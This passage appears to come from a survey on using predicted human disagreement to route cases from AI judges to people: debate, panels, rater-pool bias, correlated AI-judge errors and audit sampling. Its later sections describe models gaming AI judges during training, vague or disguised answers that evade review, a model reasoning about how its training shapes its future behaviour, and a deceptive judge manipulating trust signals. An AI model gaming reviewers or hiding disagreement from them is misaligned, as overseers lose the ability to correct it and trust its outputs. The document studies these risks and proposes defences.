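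However, the workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had just failed to agree on it. Before the discussion, workers could predict whether others would disagree with 61% accuracy for the sentences, but no better than chance for sarcasm. Once the researchers accounted for the reasons, sarcasm cases were no harder to resolve than the factual ones. A router should therefore choose a destination for each case rather than treat every dispute on a "subjective" task as unresolvable.

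The form of the discussion also affects accuracy. *Cicero* (2019) describes a system in which workers argued in real time about each other's reasoning. Their accuracy at extracting relations from text rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points with earlier systems that only showed workers general justifications.

### Expert adjudication

In medical adjudication, specialists discuss a case until they agree on a diagnosis or grade. Raghu and colleagues treated grades from such discussions as the correct answers for their retinal images, so their results can't show that discussion made the doctors more accurate. But their models predict where adjudicators will overrule the individual graders, which is what a router needs to know when choosing cases to send to adjudication.

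Adjudicators may also need context beyond the disputed item. *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, by Schaekermann, Law and colleagues, examines medical recordings that experts label in sequence, where the interpretation of one case can affect others. Sending an expert only the disputed segment could leave out information they need.

It is less clear how closely the expert's field has to match the case. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that grading within their own specialty affected how much doctors disagreed. However, the researchers had to guess each doctor's specialty from the cases the doctor had graded, so they could easily have missed an effect.

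### Debate between AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI picks one. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a form of scalable oversight, hoping that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. Results in 2024 were mixed. Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When the debaters had no such advantage, Kenton and colleagues found that debate was not consistently better than asking the judge directly.

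Two later experiments with human judges had more positive results. Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge fact-checked claims about the disease. GPT-4o played both debaters, and the judges could question them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific topics, such as mirror life. Both teams compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, and that answer was wrong about half the time.

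| Study | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3%, 57.6% | 51.3%, 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate mainly protected people from bad advice. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser and 8.6% of debates. But each session took about 11 minutes. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers took under two and a half minutes per sentence without help, so one debate might take as much reviewer time as four or five ordinary ratings.

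The larger gain in the second row is weaker evidence than it appears. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of their participants to start with a false belief about the topic, and the debate group's initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the improvement could come from people losing confidence in a false belief and then guessing. The percentages also imply that the group had only 92 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is better than chance.

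Combining several judges' verdicts after a debate raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5% with a majority vote and from 45.8% to 65.3% with a weighted vote. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. This differs from the crowd-worker results, perhaps because the debaters had already raised the arguments a discussion would have brought out.

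AI judges benefited less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though not significantly. Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts, after telling some of them to hold false beliefs. Requiring three copies of one model to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority tended to give way whether or not they were right. In seven-judge panels drawn from several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. A company that uses an AI panel should therefore mix the models and let the judges vote without forcing them to agree.

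Debate can also be part of training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge supplying the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to get wrong answers past the judge. When the same model also learned to criticise solutions, the judge stayed reliable for longer and peak accuracy was 74.7% instead of 72.6%. They had to cap critique length because in early runs the critic won almost every time by writing a lot. They name "subjective value judgments" among the tasks that need methods like debate, but this experiment used mathematics, where answers can be checked.

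#### Debate on questions of value

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on moral dilemmas and contentious questions. Four models debated 145 questions before an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The questions had no correct answers, so the researchers could not measure accuracy and instead studied what made a debater win.

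The results are a reason not to let an AI judge's verdict settle a conflict of values. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the position they already held, even though another AI rated their arguments for the opposite position as better. When given a description of a judge's opinions, the models tended to choose the side that judge would like, even if it was not their own. A debate might still help a human panel by laying out the arguments, but this experiment had no human judges.

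None of these debate studies selected its cases by predicted disagreement. Rahman and colleagues wanted checkable claims with plausible false versions, the 2026 experiment used topics that few people know about, and Kenton and colleagues used mathematics. The moral questions came from existing collections, and the researchers dropped any question if rewording it changed a model's answer, which may have removed some of the most finely balanced ones. Nobody knows yet whether debate helps on the cases that a disagreement router would send to it.

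### Whose values decide?

When raters disagree because their values conflict, whoever chooses the reviewers largely determines the outcome, so escalating the case doesn't make the decision neutral. Suppose a post insults a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and 70% of that group would remove it, compared with 30% of everyone else. On a panel that mirrors the population, about 34% would vote for removal, so the post would probably stay up. If the group had half the seats, the panel would be evenly split. If it had all of them, the post would probably come down.

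Critics can object that escalation only moves the choice of whose values count. The developer has already made part of that choice by deciding whose ratings the forecaster learns from and how much predicted disagreement is needed before people see a case.

Research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI systems that serve people with different values, offers some answers. A 2024 roadmap by Sorensen and colleagues describes three options. A model can present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a perspective that the user or community selects, or give different answers in the same proportions as a population would. Wawer and Chudziak cite the roadmap for the point that standard training on human preferences narrows the range of views a model expresses, so keeping that training unchanged isn't neutral either.

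Each option still involves a choice. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable enough to include, and whether racist views are among them. Letting users select a perspective works well for questions about their own lives, but less well when the answer could harm somebody else. If 55% of people would answer a request and 45% would refuse it, matching the population's proportions would treat otherwise identical users differently by chance. None of these options settles whether a platform should remove a post for everyone.

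An AI judge working alone still involves a choice about whose judgments count. If it always follows the predicted majority, it gives an equal vote to every rater the developer happened to hire, and the minority always loses. Gordon and colleagues' jury system at least requires the developer to state who is on the jury, so others can object to its composition. A panel with published membership rules goes further if it also gives reasons and hears appeals, because the people affected then know whom to challenge.

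That is an argument about legitimacy, and it has little experimental support so far. None of the experiments above sent disagreements about values to a representative panel or an accountable official, or measured whether the people who lost thought the process was fair.

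## When does predicted agreement hide real disagreement?

Debates, panels and officials can help only with the cases a router sends them. If the forecaster predicts agreement on an item that people would contest, the AI judge's verdict stands and no person reviews the item. Some of these misses happen because the forecasts are weak, especially on the items that divide people most sharply. A much better model would still miss others, because the human ratings or AI votes the forecasts are based on overstate how much people agree.

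### Too few raters

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that most rating tasks use only three to five raters per item. With so few raters, a contested item can easily get a unanimous vote. If a share p of suitable raters would vote yes, then n randomly chosen raters all agree with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

| True split | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters | 20 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
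| 50–50 | 25% | 6% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 80–20 | 52% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90–10 | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

Suppose raters split 80–20 on one item in five and fully agree on the rest. With three raters per item, about 12% of the unanimous votes would come from contested items, and with five raters, about 8%. All of these votes would count as perfect agreement in a forecaster's training data.

Having few raters per item is a bigger problem when testing a predictor than when training it. In training, sampling errors partly cancel out across thousands of similar items, and a developer can correct the average for the number of raters. Baumler and colleagues concluded that five ratings per comment were generally enough to train their predictor of disagreement about toxicity. A test, though, scores each item separately. If the true split on an item is 80–20, five raters will all agree about a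 third of the time, and a correct forecast of disagreement will look like a false alarm.

A developer can deal with this by collecting many more ratings on a small random set of items. If raters split 80–20 on an item, 14 ratings give a 95% chance of finding at least one dissenter. A 90–10 split requires 29. The developer can then repeatedly draw five of those ratings at random to see how many contested items its normal process would miss. Distinguishing two opposed camps from a general spread of opinion takes even more raters. Zhang and Çöltekin note that the standard tests for a two-peaked distribution are unstable with about five ratings.

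### A narrow pool of raters

Extra ratings don't help if the people who would object are not in the rater pool. Baumler and colleagues used hate-speech data in which most raters were white, straight and cisgender, and very few comments targeted people like them. They warn that a classifier trained on such a pool could systematically miss content that privileged groups do not find harmful, even if it predicts the full split of ratings. It could also flag harmless speech by members of marginalised groups. Age can have a similar effect. Davani and colleagues point out that crowd workers are mostly young, while older adults can have distinct views on ageing.

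Aroyo and colleagues built DICES to measure such differences. In one part of it, 104 people in the US each judged the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes one where the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Overall, 61 raters called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. But 70% of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. At those rates, most of a five-person panel would call it unsafe about 84% of the time if all five raters were Black, and about 25% of the time if all five were White.

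Homan and colleagues modelled the ratings that 252 people in the US and India gave to 1,340 conversations. Race alone and gender alone had little clear effect once the model held other factors constant, but combinations of the two mattered. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to see a problem. A company could therefore match the population's share of each race and each gender and still recruit too few people from a combination that matters.

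Experts and ordinary raters also differed. A trust-and-safety expert labelled each of the 350 conversations, and a pool of five experts checked the label. The crowd's majority verdict differed from the expert label on 34% of the conversations. On 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and on 4% the reverse. The experts also write guidelines for raters, so they may have applied rules that the crowd did not know, and the comparison can't show who was right. But a forecaster trained only on expert labels could predict firm agreement where most ordinary raters would take the opposite view.

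No company can recruit for every possible combination of traits, so it needs to find out which ones matter for its task. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, propose a ratio for this, the Group Association Index:

index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

The index divides agreement within a group by the group's agreement with outsiders, with both corrected for chance. An index of 1 means that members agree with each other as much as with outsiders. On DICES, the index for White men was 0.218/0.173 = 1.26, partly because they chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. For Asian women it was 0.073/0.134 = 0.54. They agreed with outsiders more than with one another, so it would be a mistake to treat them as having a single view. Neither age nor gender alone had a significant effect. The groups were small, with nine White men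 and nine Asian women, and only the White men's index remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

The groups that matter also change with the task. Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the same measure to D3, a dataset in which 4,309 people from eight world regions rated how offensive social media comments were. Age mattered, and the index was significantly high in six of the eight regions. They suggest collecting many ratings from a broad pool early in a project, then using the results to decide whom to recruit for the rest.

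### A small group that dissents together

Even a well-chosen pool of raters can hide a dissenting group if the router uses only the overall split. Suppose 20 people rate a joke, and only the two who belong to the group it mocks call it offensive. The chance that two randomly drawn votes differ is 0.18, compared with 0.42 for a 14–6 vote, so a router with a small review budget would probably settle the case automatically. The case would get the same score if the two dissenters had nothing in common.

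Fleisig and colleagues argue that the majority may be wrong in cases like this, because members of the targeted group may have relevant experience or know the context better. To find such cases, a router has to compare groups. The simplest measure is the difference between the percentage of the targeted group who object and the percentage of everyone else who object. In this case, the difference is 100 percentage points.

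Another measure is how much of the variance lies between groups. The total variance here is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The part between groups is

Σ w(p_g − p)²

where w is a group's share of the raters, p_g is the share of that group that objects, and p is the share of all raters that does. For the joke this is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, so group membership accounts for all of the disagreement. If the two objectors had come from the other 18 people instead, it would account for only about 1%.

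With two people, the pattern could still be a coincidence. There are 190 ways to choose two people out of 20, so if dissent had nothing to do with group membership, the two dissenters would be these two people once in 190 times. The significance test that Prabhakaran and colleagues use works on the same principle. It shuffles the group labels among the raters many times, leaves the ratings as they are, and counts how often the result is as extreme as the real one. A one-in-190 chance is fairly convincing for a single joke, but among 10,000 items with 18–2 votes, about 53 would show this pattern by luck. A router should therefore ask more members of the group, which costs little and will soon show whether the objection is widely shared.

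Ordinary data collection would often miss this pattern. If the group makes up a tenth of the pool and each item gets five random raters, 59% of items will have no rater from the group. Predicting the group's ratings can partly make up for their absence. Fleisig and colleagues' model predicted the targeted group's average rating 22% better than a baseline that did not model individual raters. A router could escalate an item when the predicted difference between the targeted group and everyone else is large, even if the predicted overall split is small. It would still miss cases where the model fails to identify whom a comment targets.

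Demographic groups are also only a rough guide to who will dissent. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture did. Dissenters may share an outlook that cuts across race, age and gender. The same comparisons work for groups defined by values or past ratings. But a developer that uses past ratings to form the groups has to test them on new items, because raters grouped because they agreed will always look cohesive on the items used to group them.

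### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Agreement among AI judges can also be mistaken for agreement among people. AI judges cost less than human raters, and disagreement between models carries some information about disagreement between people. But if the judges miss the same things, their unanimity is weak evidence that people would agree. This may have happened in Wawer and Chudziak's study, on posts where the five AI moderators agreed and people did not.

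Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. Raw agreement is misleading here, since accurate models agree often by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. The usual correction is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

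If the two models are in fact both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, this gives (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' own measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer, and does not count two different wrong answers as agreement.

Researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Nine AI judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after a correction for accuracy. These tests used questions with known answers, but on a contested item the same tendency would make an AI panel look more certain than it should.

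Later studies express the overlap as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The k judges count as k votes if their errors are independent, but as only one vote if their errors always coincide. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested judges from seven model families on items with 100 human labels each. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested panels that chose the better of two chatbot answers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check labels for online shopping.

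| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, various models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

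Adding similar judges soon stops helping. At Kohli's correlation of 0.39, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and on 29 of those their answer differed from the human majority's. If the judges had made independent errors, they would almost never have all agreed on an answer that differed from the majority's.

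In these figures, Kohli counts a verdict as an error only if it differs from the majority label, so a unanimous panel that sides with 55 of 100 raters is correct. Some of the other 290 unanimous verdicts may also have hidden a large minority, but the study doesn't report how many. In this respect, it understates the problem for a router.

Hossain and colleagues' figure for the three leading models may overstate how correlated their errors are. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, so a few wrong reference labels could account for a large part of the apparent errors, and all three models would share those errors. If 3% of the labels were wrong and each model made independent mistakes on 5% of the pairs, the measured correlation would already be about 0.33. The researchers found that mislabelling hardly changes the correlation, but they report that check for the small open models,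 which make far more mistakes of their own. On a second dataset, of safety preferences, the leading models' correlation was 0.60 and their accuracy was only 71%. There the three models often agreed with each other against the human label, which should worry anyone using them in place of raters.

Choosing judges from different companies may not solve this. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference for leading models, with correlations of 0.40 between Gemini judges and 0.42 between judges from different providers. Mixing strong and weak models worked better, since the correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. The mixed panel of 11 was less accurate than the three leading models on the first dataset (91.5% of pairs compared with 93.3%), but more accurate on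 the safety preferences (71.3% compared with 68.0%).

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to estimate how accurate the AI judges are and which mistakes they share. If the set is used to decide which cases get more human review, each item should have many human ratings. A company can then measure how often human raters disagree when its AI judges all agree, and use that rate instead of treating nine matching votes as nine independent pieces of evidence.

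### Misses that never produce a label

All of these errors can persist because the router controls which items people see. Suppose a new insult spreads online, and the forecaster, which was not trained on it, predicts that everyone will find it harmless. The router settles those posts automatically, so nobody rates them and the next version of the forecaster is trained without evidence that the prediction was wrong. People do review items with high predicted disagreement, so retraining only on reviewed items corrects forecasts that were too high but not those that were too low. The problem gets worse if the company adds the AI judge's verdicts on unreviewed items to the training data as if people had agreed with them.

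The active learning method of Baumler and colleagues has a mild form of this problem. Its disagreement predictor never learns from later ratings. If the predictor and the main model both wrongly predict agreement on some kind of comment, the method collects no new ratings that could correct them.

The company can break the loop by having people rate a random sample of the unflagged items, whatever their forecasts. Suppose it audits 300 items this way and finds no contested cases. If 1% of all unflagged items were contested, the chance of finding none among 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1% for the raters it used. If it finds three contested cases instead, its best estimate is 1%, with a 95% upper limit of about 2.6%. Even a 1% rate would mean 10,000 contested cases among a million unflagged items.

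That calculation assumes that the audit detects every contested item it samples. With five raters, about a third of items that split 80–20 would look unanimous. If the contested items all split 80–20, finding no dissent in 300 audited items would only show that fewer than about 1.5% of unflagged items are contested. An audit needs more raters per item than routine work does, and this is practical because it covers so few items.

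An overall rate can also hide a problem in one language or topic. If posts about a particular religion make up 1% of the unflagged items, an audit of 300 will include about three of them. If none of the three is contested, the true rate for those posts could still be as high as 63%. A company worried about a particular kind of item should sample it separately.

The audited items should then go into the training data, weighted by how rarely the company samples them. If it audits one in every 1,000 unflagged items but people review every flagged one, each audited item should count 1,000 times as much as a flagged one. Otherwise the thousands of flagged items will outweigh the few audited items that show where the forecaster missed disagreement. Weights this large make training noisy, so it helps to pool several months of audits.

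An audit can't find objections that its raters don't share. Suppose a tenth of users belong to a group with no members in the rater pool, and that group objects to 5% of the unflagged items while everyone else accepts them. An audit of 300 items will miss all of these objections. An audit of 30,000 will miss them too, though it will estimate more precisely how often the existing raters disagree. AI judges can't replace the missing raters if they learned from the same pool or miss the same objections. The company has to recruit some auditors from outside its usual pool, particularly from groups that the content discusses. User appeals can also reveal such items, but only when someone learns of a decision and contests it.

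## Can the forecast be gamed?

Because the forecast determines which cases people see, several parties could gain by distorting it. No published study appears to have tested whether a person or an AI system can game a disagreement forecaster. The closest evidence comes from models trained against AI judges. Many of these models learned to win approval without getting better at the task, which can happen without any intention to deceive.

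### Who could gain

An AI system in training benefits from a falsely low forecast of disagreement if escalation lowers its reward. A developer might penalize escalation on purpose to save reviewers' time, but the penalty can also arise by accident. Suppose the AI judge approves 90% of a chatbot's answers on contested questions and human reviewers approve 70%. Answers that avoid human review then receive higher rewards on average, so training reinforces wording that keeps the forecast low, even though the forecast isn't part of the reward.

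Whether the AI judge gains from gaming the forecast depends on how the developer scores it. If the score is the share of verdicts that people later overturn, a judge that predicts raters will agree on every case will look perfect, because nobody will review its verdicts.

Organised raters may want to get a case escalated or to prevent its escalation, and getting it escalated takes far fewer votes. Suppose 20 honest raters are unanimous about a post, and a case counts as contested when the chance that two votes differ is above 0.18. Three organised dissenters are enough to make the case contested. If the 20 had split evenly, a group trying to prevent escalation would need to add 80 votes to one side. Because the router uses forecasts, either group would have to do this on enough similar posts to change what the forecaster learns.

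People paid for reviews have a reason to want more of them. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) considers a specialist who charges per case and whose partner alters the inputs so that the router sends the specialist more work. In the paper's experiments, small input changes could send cases to the wrong decision-maker or overload one of them. The paper also presents a training method that resists such changes. This is the closest test of an attack on a router, but that router chose between a model and experts by their expected cost, not predicted disagreement.

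The operator saves money by flagging fewer cases. A company that handles a million items a month and cuts its flag rate from 5% to 2% avoids 30,000 reviews a month. It can raise the threshold or hire raters who think alike, without tampering with the forecaster.

An operator might also want to flag more cases for review. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. It trains its model to be unsure about those applicants, then sends them into a long review. For a yes-or-no decision, the model might put 55% on the correct answer and 45% on the other. It still picks the correct answer, so an accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem. A platform could do something similar by predicting rater disagreement on the posts of a group it dislikes and leaving them in a slow queue.

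### Selection is enough

Suppose a developer has a chatbot write 16 drafts of each answer and keeps the one with the lowest predicted disagreement. Assume predicted and true disagreement are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.4, close to what the better forecasts from text achieve. The lowest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations below the mean, so the forecast falls by that amount. True disagreement falls by only 0.4 × 1.77, or about 0.7 standard deviations.

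Routing gets worse by more than these averages suggest. Suppose the router used to escalate the 5% of drafts with the highest forecasts, and its threshold hasn't changed. It now escalates practically nothing, because all 16 drafts of an answer would have to exceed the threshold. About 0.6% of the chosen drafts are still as contested as the top 5% used to be, and nobody reviews them.

The correlation of 0.4 is probably too high here. Researchers measured such correlations across different items, where much of the signal comes from the topic, but 16 drafts of one answer share a topic. If the correlation within that set were 0.1, true disagreement would fall by less than 0.2 standard deviations, and about 3.4% of the chosen drafts would still be contested.

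In this simple case, a careful developer could correct the forecast. If forecasts and actual disagreement are jointly normal, a draft with a very low forecast has the same expected disagreement whether or not someone chose it for its low forecast, so the developer only needs to know the correlation to make the correction. Training is harder to correct for because it changes how the chatbot writes, and the new answers may be unlike any used to measure the forecaster's accuracy.

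### Answers that only look agreeable

A lower forecast sometimes means that the chatbot's answer has improved. Suppose a user asks whether it is rude to recline an aeroplane seat. The chatbot usually says yes, and raters disagree about that answer. After being trained to lower the forecast, the chatbot might instead explain that airlines allow reclining, that many passengers mind it at mealtimes, and that it helps to look behind first. People on both sides could accept this, and it still answers the user's question.

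The chatbot might instead learn to reply that whether reclining is rude depends on the circumstances and that consideration matters. Raters would accept that too, so the forecast of agreement would be correct, but the user would learn nothing. Or the chatbot might keep calling reclining rude, but in the mild, balanced wording that the forecaster associates with agreement. The forecaster would then predict agreement even though raters would still split as before.

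A developer could catch the disguised verdict by collecting new human ratings, because people would disagree where the forecaster predicted agreement. To catch the vague answer, the developer would also have to ask whether it helped.

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, discuss a similar problem for Community Notes, the system in which users of the social network X write and rate notes on misleading posts. X publishes a note when people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Its algorithm models each rating as

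rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

where μ is the overall average, i_u is how generous the rater is, and f_u · f_n is how well the note suits the rater's viewpoint. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's score. A note that delights one side and annoys the other gets a large viewpoint term and a low score.

Li and colleagues propose training language models to write notes, with a reward based on how various kinds of users would probably rate them. They warn that a model that only maximised this reward would settle on a "safe, bland optimum". They also warn of "helpfulness hacking", where notes are persuasive but inaccurate. They suggest rewarding novelty as well and letting human raters decide which notes to publish. The paper reports no experiments on these proposals.

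Still, the Community Notes score has an advantage over a plain penalty for disagreement. If everyone rates a vague note "not helpful", the penalty doesn't apply because the raters agree, but the note still gets a low Community Notes score. A developer who wants to train for less divisive answers should therefore reward predicted approval from people with different views, not just a lack of disagreement.

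### What models learn when a judge sets the reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), an early study of human evaluators, found that training models to please people with an imperfect reward can make their answers worse and teach them to persuade people that wrong answers are right. The researchers also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, these models' explanations were often unconvincing, which led evaluators to choose "unsure".

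More recent studies replace the people with AI judges. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems. The reward came from a judge that saw each problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer. The table tracks the smaller model (half a billion parameters) on 200 problems it had not trained on.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Answers that were correct, before and after |
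|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 62%, 100% | 33%, 2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 68%, 100% | 33%, 9% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 60%, 88% | 33%, 30% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% |

Training the same model on true correctness did not detectably improve it either, so its lack of progress can't be attributed to the judges, though its declines can. Training the larger model on true correctness raised its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, while no judge produced an average gain above 3.7 points at any stage of training.

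Most of the wrong solutions that were accepted looked ordinary and read fluently. In one, the model worked out correctly that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Vague or disguised answers to contested questions would probably look just as ordinary.

The judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start let fewer wrong answers through at the end. Their initial AUROCs were between 0.68 and 0.89, while most of the disagreement forecasts described earlier scored between 0.58 and 0.78. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but these figures give no reason to expect a disagreement forecaster to be harder to game than the judges were.

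In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Without an answer key, a developer would have seen only the rising reward and could not have known when to stop. The equivalent for a disagreement forecaster would be a falling flag rate, which looks like success.

#### Which weakness comes first

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that some AI judges mark answers with no content as correct, up to 80% of the time. Lyu, Zhao and Qin studied which of these weaknesses a model exploits in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026). For each kind of empty answer, they multiplied how often the untrained model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. A model came to exploit a weakness in 12 of their 36 main training runs. The kind with the highest product came first in all 12 of those runs, while the kind the judge accepted most often came first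 in only six.

One would expect this without any intent on the model's part. Training can only strengthen an answer that the model happens to produce and the judge happens to reward. The researchers had to plant the empty answers in the model's earlier training data because the model almost never produced them on its own. Control runs without the planted answers showed no exploitation.

Chatbots often give vague answers, so vagueness would probably spread during training before a rarer trick that works more reliably. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers are vague and the forecaster wrongly clears 60% of those, while 0.1% contain an odd turn of phrase and the forecaster wrongly clears 95% of those. In a training step with 256 answers, about three vague answers would earn an undeserved reward, compared with about one answer containing the odd phrase every four steps.

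In these runs, exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem, so a reward counts for more when it is rare. If only one answer earns a reward, it scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the group's average, but if seven do, each scores only about 0.35 above. On a contested question, a good forecaster would flag most of the drafts, so a draft it missed would be reinforced more strongly. If the same holds for disagreement forecasts, a chatbot would learn to game them fastest on the questions that most need review.

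### Gaming on purpose

A capable model might also distort a forecast deliberately. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts of routine behavioural tests at the safety lab Apollo Research. In some, the language model GLM-5.3 reasoned, unprompted, that developers might train on its answers and that its current actions could make similar behaviour more likely later. In the paper's examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a model could protect bad goals in the same way, by behaving well until training ends. Their best guess is that this reasoning grew out of reward-seeking during training.

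A model that can reason about its training could in principle also reason about what triggers a review, though none of these examples involves a disagreement forecast. A model can misjudge what earns reward, however. OpenAI describes how a model might recognise a safety test but conclude that it rewards following every instruction, when it rewards refusing dangerous ones.

The judge is another weak point. Lail acknowledges having no defence against a deceptive judge that manipulates the signals used in its trust score. One of those signals is the judge's stated confidence. In simulations, the method performed well when this confidence was exactly backwards, because it learned to invert it. It did worst when the confidence carried no information and the quality of the forecasts varied. Its advantage over choosing cases by entropy then fell from about 50 percentage points of the best possible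 gain to 3.6. Adding a signal that did not come from the judge raised the advantage to only 23.5 points.

A deceptive judge could be harder to handle than any of these simulated judges. It might earn a high trust score by forecasting accurately on the kinds of items that people usually label, then give false forecasts on the rest.

### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to keep the forecast out of the reward, but the developer then loses the chance to train for answers that are truly less divisive. If human reviewers are stricter than the AI judge, training will also still accidentally reward answers that avoid human review. To prevent that, the developer could have people rate a random sample of the answers that the router let through, and lower the AI judge's scores to match. A company that picks the version of its chatbot that causes the fewest reviews is also selecting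 for low forecasts, even if the forecast was never part of the reward.

Using separate models for answering, judging and forecasting keeps the answering model's training from changing the other two. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model learned to argue about moral questions while acting as its own judge, so training changed the judge as well. A separate, frozen forecaster would avoid this problem, but it would mean running another model, and its forecasts would go out of date.

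Separate models can still share weaknesses, as with the AI panels in the previous section. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when one judge rejected a correct answer, most of the other judges also rejected it in 61% to 88% of cases, compared with 16% to 36% when the first judge accepted the correct answer. A forecaster trained on many people's ratings would at least have information that a general-purpose AI judge may lack.

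Averaging several models has the same limit. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that groups of reward models made reward hacking less severe but did not end it, because all the members made some of the same errors. Groups worked better when their members' training differed from the earliest stage rather than only in the last. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. Adding members removes their independent errors, but if they share a bias, the trained model ends up fitted to that bias.

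Developers can also make the judge harder to fool, though the gains vary. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested instructions to judge conservatively on ten judges of answers about images. The instructions improved the rejection of wrong answers by 25% overall, but the rate rose by 22.7 percentage points for one judge and fell by one point for another. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic alongside the model, but the word limits on their critic left it less room for careful arguments.

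Before training begins, a developer could apply Lyu and colleagues' calculation to the forecaster. The developer would have people rate a sample of the chatbot's drafts, then look for common kinds of answer on which the forecaster wrongly predicts agreement. This requires many ratings per draft. Fixing one weakness also may not be enough. In four further runs, the researchers used a rule to block one kind of empty answer, and each time the model came to exploit a different one.

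Random review, described in the previous section, is the only defence that cannot be evaded by changing an item's wording, because the text does not affect which items people see. However, it takes up reviewers' time with items that are mostly uncontroversial.

#### Raters and operators

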